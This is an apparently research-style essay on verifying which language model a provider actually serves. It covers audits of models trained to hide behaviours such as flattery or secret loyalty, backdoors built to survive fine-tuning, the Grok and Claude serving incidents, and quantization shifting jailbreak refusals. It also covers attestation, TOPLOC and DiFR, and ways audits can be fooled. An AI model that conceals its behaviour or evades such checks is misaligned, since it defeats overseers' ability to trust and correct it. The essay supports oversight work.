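Some experimental evidence also favours black-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, more than any tool that read or altered the model's internal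 activity did.

This evidence is limited, partly because many of the behaviours were broad habits that affect ordinary replies. The best tools' gains also came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were modest on models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. In a separate set of experiments, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box auditing succeeded more often when a model mentioned its hidden bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Such an audit would find no evidence of a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a signed input.

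Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need access to the weights. A finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about the remaining inputs without further assumptions. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, study what the model represents internally, and fine-tune it to see whether dangerous abilities resurface. In their example, black-box tests of whether a model panders to users' politics can only show that it did not do so in the cases tried. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be stronger evidence. When lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

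They are right about conclusions that rest on rare behaviour or on the weights themselves, and AuditBench doesn't contradict this, since it mostly tests how well current tools find common behaviours. As an extreme example, another theorem in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same output for every input but does not change at all under the standard method of fine-tuning. Suppose an auditor fine-tuned the converted network, saw no dangerous abilities emerge, and reported that it was safe to let customers fine-tune it. If the provider then served the original network, every reply would be the same as before, but the auditor's conclusion could be false.

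## Same weights, different behaviour: Grok and Claude in 2025

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that "the model file never changes" and that every server loads the same frozen copy (quoted in Willison, 2024). He added that all the servers ran the same software and that the temperature had not changed. A weights hash could have confirmed his claim about the file, but not his claims about the software and temperature. In 2025, xAI and Anthropic had serious failures in parts of their systems that a weights hash does not cover.

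### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X mention it in a post. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

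xAI reversed the change. It admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised extra checks. It also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

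The July failure was worse. xAI updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The faulty code was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to "reply to the post just like a human". A model that follows them will imitate an extremist post and stay polite with a polite one. But in some cases Grok made Nazi references without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's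 'horrific behavior'*.

If xAI's explanation is right, a weights hash would have matched before, during and after both failures. The evidence for that explanation is xAI's own account, although the instructions are consistent with the behaviour.

A behavioural test could have caught either failure, but only if it was run through the right channel while the failure was happening. The May change was to the bot's prompt on X, so tests through another channel would probably have missed it. In July the code was live for 16 hours, so an auditor who tested once a day, at an hour unrelated to xAI's updates, would have had a two-thirds chance of testing during that time. The chance would have been about 10% with a weekly test and about 2% with a monthly one.

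xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions, but a published prompt is only a declaration, like a model name. xAI had already posted its prompts after the May incident, and this did not prevent the one in July. Someone who reads the published file cannot tell whether other code adds to it before the text reaches the model.

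Later that month xAI found a problem that could arise without any change to the prompt. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI adjusted the prompt to stop this. Until then, a change in the web could have changed the answer while a combined hash of the weights and the prompt stayed the same.

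### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's failures in August and September 2025 were less shocking and much better documented. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped:

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Would a weights hash have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | 0.8%, rising to 16% | Only on those servers, and only if they held different weights |
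| Rare tokens became likely | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published | No |
| The likeliest token disappeared | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; Opus 3, until 12 September; probably some Sonnet 4 requests | Not published | No |

In the first fault, the routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made this much more common on 29 August, and the share of requests misrouted peaked two days later. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud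 service, and it was below 0.0004% on Google's, so an auditor who tested the model through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

It is unclear whether those servers held the same weights. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guesses that they ran a differently trained version. If he is right, this was an accidental partial substitution. An auditor who hashed the file on an ordinary server would have found a match whether or not he is right.

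The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies.

The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Before picking a token, the software on these chips used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely candidates. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, but the bug sometimes made it drop the most likely token.

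The bug existed before August. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related rounding problem. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Near 10, the 16-bit format can only represent multiples of 0.0625, so 10.01 and 10.02 both become 10, while the 32-bit format keeps them apart. Two steps of the program could therefore rank different tokens first. On 26 August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and could depend on whether a debugging tool was running, so the same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next.

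### Why Anthropic's tests were slow to show it

According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a test that marks only the final answer would miss. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

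The small share of affected requests also made detection harder. For a 95% chance that at least one request goes to the wrong server, an auditor needs 373 independent requests when 0.8% are affected and 18 when 16% are. Because of the sticky routing, she has to start a new conversation for each request, or nearly all of them might go to the same server. These are minimums, since she may not recognise a bad reply. With the maximum mean discrepancy test, she would need about 39 times as many replies at the 16% peak as if every request were misrouted.

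The second fault was the easiest to test for, since a simple program can look for Thai characters in English text. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. Someone with a reference copy could also have used API-TAIL's search for unlikely tokens. The third fault was harder to detect, because the second most likely token usually reads naturally. At temperature zero, correct software always picks the most likely token, so an auditor could repeat a prompt and look for changes. But ordinary rounding differences also cause some changes, so she would need to know how many to expect.

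Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and has made them more sensitive. Even so, it had similar trouble the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its coding products:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and told users so. It reversed this on 7 April.
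- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

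The endpoint for programmers was unaffected, so an auditor who tested only that endpoint would have passed the models while people using the coding tool got worse results.

### Precision and refusals

A weights hash detects a compressed copy only if the provider saves the copy as a new file. If the serving software rounds the weights as it loads them, the file on disk is still the audited one and its hash still matches.

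Quantization can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, first tested four compression methods on two small models. They asked each version 1,067 questions that a safe model should handle with care, and used another AI model to judge the replies. Its judgements agreed with those of human experts 92% of the time. The table gives the share of replies it judged safe:

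| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

Differences of a point or two could be chance, but some are much larger. QUIK did not reduce Llama's safety but lowered Mistral's by more than 8 points, so a provider cannot assume that a method safe for one model will be safe for another.

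The results also depended on the test. The original Llama and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse both scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety exam, but only 63.3% of the copy's replies to the open questions were safe. The exam measures whether a model knows what is safe, which is weak evidence of whether it will refuse.

Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the researchers later expanded the study to 66 quantized variants and found no method consistently safest. In his own follow-up, Kaya looked for the reason by comparing three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their compressed copies, and found shifts in opposite directions. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks,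 so it had not become better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to Qwen2.5-3B, the original then gave harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change.

Rounding changes every weight slightly, and any change of that size might have produced these shifts. To test this, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random errors of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. When he reversed the sign of the real errors, the estimated effect changed sign too. The shifts therefore depend on the exact pattern of rounding. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. An auditor who knows only that a model is "4-bit" can't predict its refusals from that, so she should test the exact copy the provider serves.

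The 8-bit copies showed no net shift, but the judge's verdict still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions, so a single changed answer is weak evidence.

A quantized model that scores well on other tests may still refuse fewer harmful requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares five models at three levels of precision. Qwen2.5-7B held up best on medical exam questions at 4 bits, but it was one of two models whose refusals of harmful medical requests fell substantially. Most of this evidence comes from small models. The effect may be weaker in the largest commercial models, because *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across compression methods.

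### What an identity record would have to cover

Taken together, these cases involve at least five parts of a deployed system, which change at very different speeds:

| Part | Example | When it changes | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, at the precision in use | Llama's 4-bit copy | With a new release or a new compressed copy | One hash |
| Serving software and compiler | Claude's missing token | Several times in three weeks | A hash for each version |
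| Routing | Sonnet 4's long-input servers | Whenever the provider shifts load | A record of which server answered |
| System prompt and default settings | Grok; Claude Code | Sometimes within days | A dated log of hashes |
| Search results, posts and earlier messages | Grok's surname | With every request | None in advance |

A single hash of the first four parts would be nearly useless. It would have changed when Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August and again when the company rolled the software back in September, so the fault and the repair would have set off the same alarm. Auditors who get alarms every few days will start to ignore them.

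Separate hashes are more practical, and some proposed manifests cover the prompt and the runtime software as well as the weights. The auditor could require the weights hash to stay fixed and test again when any other entry changes. She would rerun her questions about refusals and politics after a change to the prompt, and compare token choices after a change to the compiler. The provider should hash the prompt's fixed text separately from anything filled in for each user, such as a name or the date, or the hash will differ in every conversation.

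For search results and posts, she can record which sources the model may read, but not what they will contain, so she has to test with hostile examples, such as an extremist post whose author asks the bot for its opinion.

Such a log would have exposed the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May only if the person who edited the prompt could not also approve the new hash. xAI's review process was supposed to keep those roles separate, but one employee's change bypassed it.

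## Attestable audits: tying a weights hash to a running machine

A log of hashes records what a provider says it runs. An auditor also needs evidence that the machines answering users run the models in that log, and the hashes and signatures that developers publish for their models do not provide it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for signing models in which one digital signature covers a list of all the files in a release, each with its hash. The list includes the weights and the configuration file, which supplies many of the default sampling settings. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users to confirm, before checking the signature, that they have not added, removed or changed any files.

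Google (2025) says the purpose of signing is to prevent tampering at every stage from training to use. But Sharif points out in a draft internet standard that a signature on stored files does not cover the model's replies. An auditor who finds a matching hash in June can therefore conclude that the developer still publishes the audited file, but not that the server has loaded it.

### From a file to a running machine

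Attestation can close this gap. When a trusted execution environment (TEE, also called an enclave) starts, the processor hashes the software image it loads, producing a hash called the *measurement*. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on protecting relays, describes the next steps. The hardware signs the measurement together with a few bytes that the caller supplies. An auditor uses a fresh random number for those bytes so that the provider cannot replay an old report. She then checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected one.

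The hardware measures what the machine loads at launch, but the weights usually load later, from disk. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in TEEs, therefore adds the weights' expected hash to the launch measurement, along with the code that checks every disk read against that hash.

Rehashing a 140-gigabyte file at every read would take far too long, so Tinfoil uses a *Merkle tree*. It cuts the file into about 34 million blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fill another 4-kilobyte block, which the program hashes in turn. Four rounds of this reduce the 34 million hashes to a single *root hash*. To check one block, the computer needs only the hashes on the path from that block to the root. The tree adds little to the size of the file:

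$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \dots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%$$

Tinfoil measured the same 0.8%. If a block fails the check, the disk returns an error and the serving program never receives the data. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with these checks, but the model runs at full speed once its weights are in GPU memory.

Anyone can compute the root hash of an open model from its published files. Users of a closed model can see only whether the hash stays the same. Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as an alias for one fixed hash. If OpenAI had done this for gpt-5-chat-latest, anyone could have seen whether the weights changed between August and October 2025. They could not have learned from the hash alone whether an auditor had ever examined those weights.

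### Running the audit inside the machine

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, supply the missing link by running the audit itself in a TEE. Their design is for a developer that will not hand over its weights and an auditor who will not reveal her questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them. The audit runs as follows:

1. The TEE boots from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. Its attestation covers the image and the public key.
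2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends her encrypted test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes both. It runs the tests in a sandbox, so that malicious test code cannot interfere with the rest of the system.
4. The test code outputs one overall result. The hardware signs a statement that joins the hash of the model, the hash of the audit and the result. The TEE publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

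The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights.

When a user later wants to talk to the model, a new TEE downloads the audit statement and includes it in its own attestation. The provider loads the weights, and the TEE stops if their hash differs from the one in the statement. For a prompt $p$ and a reply $x$, the user receives a signature over

$$\mathrm{HASH}(M),\; p,\; x,\; R$$

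where $M$ is the model and $R$ the audit result. A user in June can therefore trace a single reply back to the weights that the auditor tested in March.

In the audit step, the published pseudocode signs the two hashes but not $R$, although the text describes all three as joined. A working version would also have to sign $R$, because otherwise someone could publish a better score next to a genuine signature.

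This design detects partial substitution much better than a behavioural check does. If a provider used a cheaper model for one request in a hundred, those replies would lack a valid signature, and the user's software could reject them immediately.

### When the file has to change

Schnabl and colleagues also have an answer to the objection that even a harmless conversion changes the hash. They add a preparation step. The developer sends the original model $M$ to a TEE, which produces the quantized copy $M_q$, hashes both and signs the pair:

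$$(h_M,\; h_{M_q})$$

If an auditor recorded $h_M$ in March and a server reports $h_{M_q}$ in June, she can now accept that the server is running a conversion of the audited file. She does not have to trust the developer's word, because the attestation also identifies the program that did the conversion. The same method should work for a change of format or a reordering.

The signed pair shows where the new file came from, but not that it behaves like the old one. This hardly matters for a change of format, but it can matter a lot for quantization. Schnabl and colleagues also propose using the pair in the riskier direction, where the auditor tests the quantized copy if the full model does not fit in the TEE, and the provider serves the full model based on that audit. In Kaya's experiments, the 4-bit copy of one Llama model resisted more jailbreaks than the original, so an audit of the copy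 would have made the original look safer than it was.

Schnabl and colleagues' experiments are too small to show how good the approximation is. On 500 prompts from a set that includes jailbreak attempts, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave toxic replies 2.4% of the time and the 16-bit model 2.6%, a difference of one reply. On the MMLU exam, the copy scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model 58.9%, though the two ran with different context sizes. An auditor who can test the exact copy that users get should do that, and use the signed pair only to establish that copy's origin.

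### What it costs

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. This made it very slow:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

At that speed, a 200-token reply takes almost two minutes. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, is for the processor without the enclave. Adding the enclave multiplies the cost by only 2.2, but that brings the ratio to about 48, based on the prices in the table. The design also starts a fresh enclave for each user session, so that nothing remains of the previous conversation, and copying the model into it takes up to two minutes.

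Newer graphics chips have a TEE mode of their own, which removes most of this cost. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with the mode on and off:

| | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 1 request at a time | 117 | 99 | −15.38% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at a time | 971 | 943 | −2.88% |
| Wait for the first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9.23% |
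| Wait for the first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16.18% |

The 2.88% overhead is the most relevant figure for commercial providers, because they handle many requests at once and charge by the token. It comes from a small model on a single chip, while the largest models need several chips. If the overhead for those models is anywhere near as low, it is not a good reason for a provider to refuse attestation.

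### A certificate for a tested property

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, writes that when software is closed, an outsider with a matching hash can confirm only that "something with this digest" is running, and must trust the developer about everything else. Imamura's proposal resembles the 2025 design in name and method but is more general. Its certificate links a tested property to a hash, and any machine that can prove which hash it loaded can use the certificate.

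For a language model, the property might be a score on a test of resistance to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document it reads. A testing program with public source code runs the benchmark in a TEE. The hardware then signs a hash of the record

$$d = (h_S,\; \mathit{Conf},\; \mathit{Verdict})$$

where $h_S$ is the weights hash, $\mathit{Conf}$ the configuration of the test and $\mathit{Verdict}$ the score. (The full record has two more entries, which matter mainly for compiled software.) Later, an open-source server in another TEE hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash in its attestation. If it equals $h_S$, the user knows that the model now running is the one that got the score, and nobody has had to show her the weights.

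An attestable audit combines a behavioural check, run once in the TEE, with an identity check, which compares hashes to apply the test result to every later deployment. The testing program works like a compiler checking a class against its declared interface, but it is less thorough because it only samples the model's behaviour. A genuine certificate can therefore cover weights that contain a backdoor.

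A developer can also run many tests and show only the certificates it likes. If an unsafe model passes a noisy test one time in 20, a developer that runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one pass. Imamura recommends that users specify in advance which test configurations they require. This stops the developer from picking an easy test, but not from repeating a noisy one, so users should also ask for a record of every run.

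Imamura's design makes the test configuration public, so a developer can train its model to do well on the test. The 2025 protocol is a better choice for an auditor who relies on secret questions.

Certificates also stop being valid if the chip maker finds a vulnerability and revokes the firmware they were issued under. The developer then has to repeat the test on an updated machine, which takes only computing time because the model's weights and their hash stay the same.

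So far the proposal is a sketch where language models are concerned. Imamura's prototype checks Python programs for security flaws.

### Hashing the whole system

The Grok and Claude failures showed that checking the weights is not enough, and a TEE can also measure the other parts of a deployed system. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs such a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to it, but applicants need to know that the agency used the declared model and rubric on their proposals.

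The agency publishes a *manifest* when it adopts its policy. The manifest is a signed list of four hashes, one each for the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the runtime software. When the TEE starts, the hardware measures the same components, and an outside verifier compares the measurement with the manifest.

The TEE also produces a signed record for each proposal. It contains hashes of:

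- the file the applicant submitted
- the cleaned-up text, without hidden characters or metadata
- the complete input to the model, including the prompt and the rubric
- the model's output.

An applicant who appeals can ask an auditor to confirm that the model scored her actual proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards. A chatbot's operator could keep similar records, with the hash of the complete input also covering search results and users' posts.

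*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related design in which the signed statement also links the model, the inputs, the system prompt and the output. The TEE hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the hash for every reply, which avoids rehashing a huge file each time. This is safe only if the server cannot load other weights while it runs.

Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency itself decides which hashes go in the manifest, and would prefer that a regulator or standards body decide.

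Bicakci acknowledges that if the approved model is biased against certain applicants, the records can be used to show only that the agency applied the biased model correctly. He has not built the system or measured its speed.

### What the auditor still has to trust

Every attestation depends on the chip maker's keys staying secret, since anyone who obtained one could sign a false report. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that users can rely on whichever maker they trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the audit questions. Cryptographic proofs avoid trusted hardware but need much more computation.

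Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated current TEEs. Imamura leaves such attacks out of his protocol analysis and advises using a neutral host, such as a cloud company whose data centres neither side can enter. This is a limitation for auditors, because a provider that serves a model from its own building has physical access to the machine and may have a motive to attack it.

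Apple runs part of its AI service on Google's machines, and says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it does not rely solely on TEEs. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation that traces back to at least two independent vendors.

The auditor also has to trust the code that the hardware measured. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* says that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". Public source code helps only if someone reads it thoroughly and confirms that it compiles to the measured image. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents that became public in November 2026. At one provider, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another, attackers exploited a flaw in the serving software inside the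 TEE. Miller also reports that four volunteer reviews, one of them his own, had missed a weakness in a third service's encryption.

Lastly, the report must come from the machine that handles the user's request. Otherwise a provider could run the audited model on one machine to produce reports and send the requests elsewhere. According to *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an attested service from the Canadian AI company Cohere, each TEE creates an encryption key and includes the public half in its attestation. The customer's software encrypts every request with that public key, so only the attested machine can read it. Google Cloud offers software kits for building a similar connection.

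The customer's own software must check the attestation. Cohere's app shows a green shield next to each protected model, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns that the shield is only a status display. Nothing connects it to the machine that served a particular request.

A relay can also use a TEE, but its attestation covers only the relay's own code. It does not show which model answered the request after the relay forwarded it to another service.

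### Who offered it in 2026

Several companies offered attested inference in 2026, mainly to protect customers' data. Their documentation covers who can read prompts in more detail than it covers the identity of the model.

| Service | Status | What the attestation or published evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Available | The serving software and a hash of the weights |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Encrypted version announced in September 2026 | Firmware, operating system, serving software and graphics chip |
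| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024, extended to Google's data centres in 2026 | All the software, which Apple undertakes to publish for inspection |
| Microsoft's Azure service, as described by Bicakci | Available | Approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt |

Cohere's list does not include a separate weights hash. The attestation covers a read-only file system, which may or may not contain the weights, so an auditor would have to ask. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported at the launch that the company planned to release the full serving stack as open source so that independent auditors could check that it does not leak data. They could also use the code to find out how the server loads its weights.

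Miller also lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, smaller companies that advertise their use of TEEs. He estimates that such providers handle 0.5% or less of the traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter. Meta uses a TEE to process WhatsApp messages with AI, according to the forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Google has a service called Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, describes the Google service's assurances as difficult to verify.

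The largest developers of closed models were still at an early stage. On 25 November, OpenAI announced that it was testing "Private Inference" with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The product was in alpha and had no published price (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*). Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference that it wrote with the security company Pattern Labs.

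A developer may also want attestation to protect its weights from theft by controlling where they run. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. If developers adopt such a system, they will already be recording which weights each machine loads, and an auditor could ask them to publish the hashes.

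## TOPLOC and DiFR: rerunning requests on a reference copy

Attestation needs special hardware and trust in its maker. An auditor who holds the audited weights can check the deployed model without either. She takes a real user request and the reply, and uses her reference copy to check whether the audited model could have produced that reply. If she picks requests at random after the provider has answered them, the provider cannot prepare for her test.

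### Why exact comparison fails

When Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies, the replies never matched exactly, even with randomness switched off. One reason is that computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000    // 1004 rounds to 1000
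1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010    // 1008 rounds to 1010
```

Graphics chips split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size are the main reason the same request gets different replies. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user cannot see or control.

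*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed 0.48% of the tokens Llama 3.1 8B picked at temperature zero on a set of mathematics problems. If such changes are independent, a 500-token reply has a 91% chance of containing at least one.

In both TOPLOC and DiFR, the auditor feeds her copy of the model the request together with the provider's reply. At each position, she looks at what the copy computes given the provider's tokens so far. This keeps one changed token from spoiling the rest of the comparison, as it could if the copy wrote its own reply. It is also faster than writing a reply, because the chip can process all the tokens at once.

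### TOPLOC: a record of the largest values

In January 2025, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect proposed in *TOPLOC* that providers keep a small record of the model's internal activity. Before a model picks a token, it computes a long list of numbers called the *last hidden state*. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values and their positions. Large values are the most stable because a small one is often the difference between two large ones, so rounding can change most of it.

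Storing the positions would take more space than storing the values, so TOPLOC encodes both in a polynomial. The provider treats each position and its value as a point. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through all 128 points, just as one straight line passes through two, and the provider stores only its 128 coefficients. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full hidden states.

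The auditor finds the 128 largest values on her own copy, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with her own values. A computer stores each value as an *exponent*, which gives its rough size, and a *mantissa*, which gives its digits. For 16-bit models, the check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8, counting only values whose exponents agree.

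In the experiments, every honest run passed, even when the provider and the auditor used different chips or different software for part of the calculation. At most 28 exponents differed in an honest run. Every run failed when the provider used another model, 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, or a hidden system prompt, including one that only told the model to praise tacos.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers set the thresholds after looking at errors from some of the same experiments and because the changes were large. With 8-bit numbers, the gap between honest and dishonest runs was small. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect quantization, but that tuning the decision rule to each model made it possible to detect 4-bit weights from the same records within a few tokens.

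TOPLOC reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than the original inference, a figure from earlier work on serving software. DiFR puts the usual speed-up at 3 to 5 times. Even with a threefold speed-up, an auditor who checks 1% of a provider's replies needs about 0.3% of the provider's computing power.

TOPLOC has a more serious gap, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A provider can generate the reply with a cheaper model, then run the audited model once over the finished text to produce the record. The record will pass because the check confirms only that the audited model processed the text, not that it wrote the text.

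### DiFR: sharing the random seed

*DiFR*, short for "divergence from reference", closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. A computer's random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the auditor knows the seed, she can repeat the provider's random draw on her own copy of the model.

Many serving programs, including vLLM, pick tokens with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. The model gives each token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, the software draws a random number $g_i$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and the token with the highest total wins:

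$$\text{total}_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

$T$ is the temperature. This method picks each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it.

Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves at", the temperature is 1, and there are three possible next tokens. The auditor's copy gives these numbers:

| Token | Score | Probability | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 2.0 | 55% | −0.3 | 1.7 |
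| dawn | 1.5 | 33% | 0.9 | **2.4** |
| midnight | 0.5 | 12% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The audited model should therefore write "dawn". An honest provider whose scores differ by 0.01 because of rounding will also get "dawn". If the provider instead runs a compressed copy that gives the three tokens scores of 2.6, 1.1 and 0.4, the totals become 2.3, 2.0 and 0.8, and the copy writes "noon". The auditor needs the seed to see that this is wrong, because "noon" is the most likely token and would otherwise raise no suspicion.

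She scores the mismatch by how far the provider's token $c$ fell short of the winning total on her copy:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

In the example, this is 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7. Rounding usually changes a token only when two totals nearly tie, so mismatches caused by rounding tend to have very small scores. She averages the scores over many tokens, capping the largest so that a few outliers cannot dominate.

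She needs many tokens because most of them match even when the provider has changed something. For the two 8-billion-parameter models in the experiments, honest set-ups matched the reference on about 99% of tokens and 4-bit copies on 92%. Replies with the wrong seed still matched on 76% to 79%, because a model often gives nearly all the probability to one next token.

### A variant that compares hidden states

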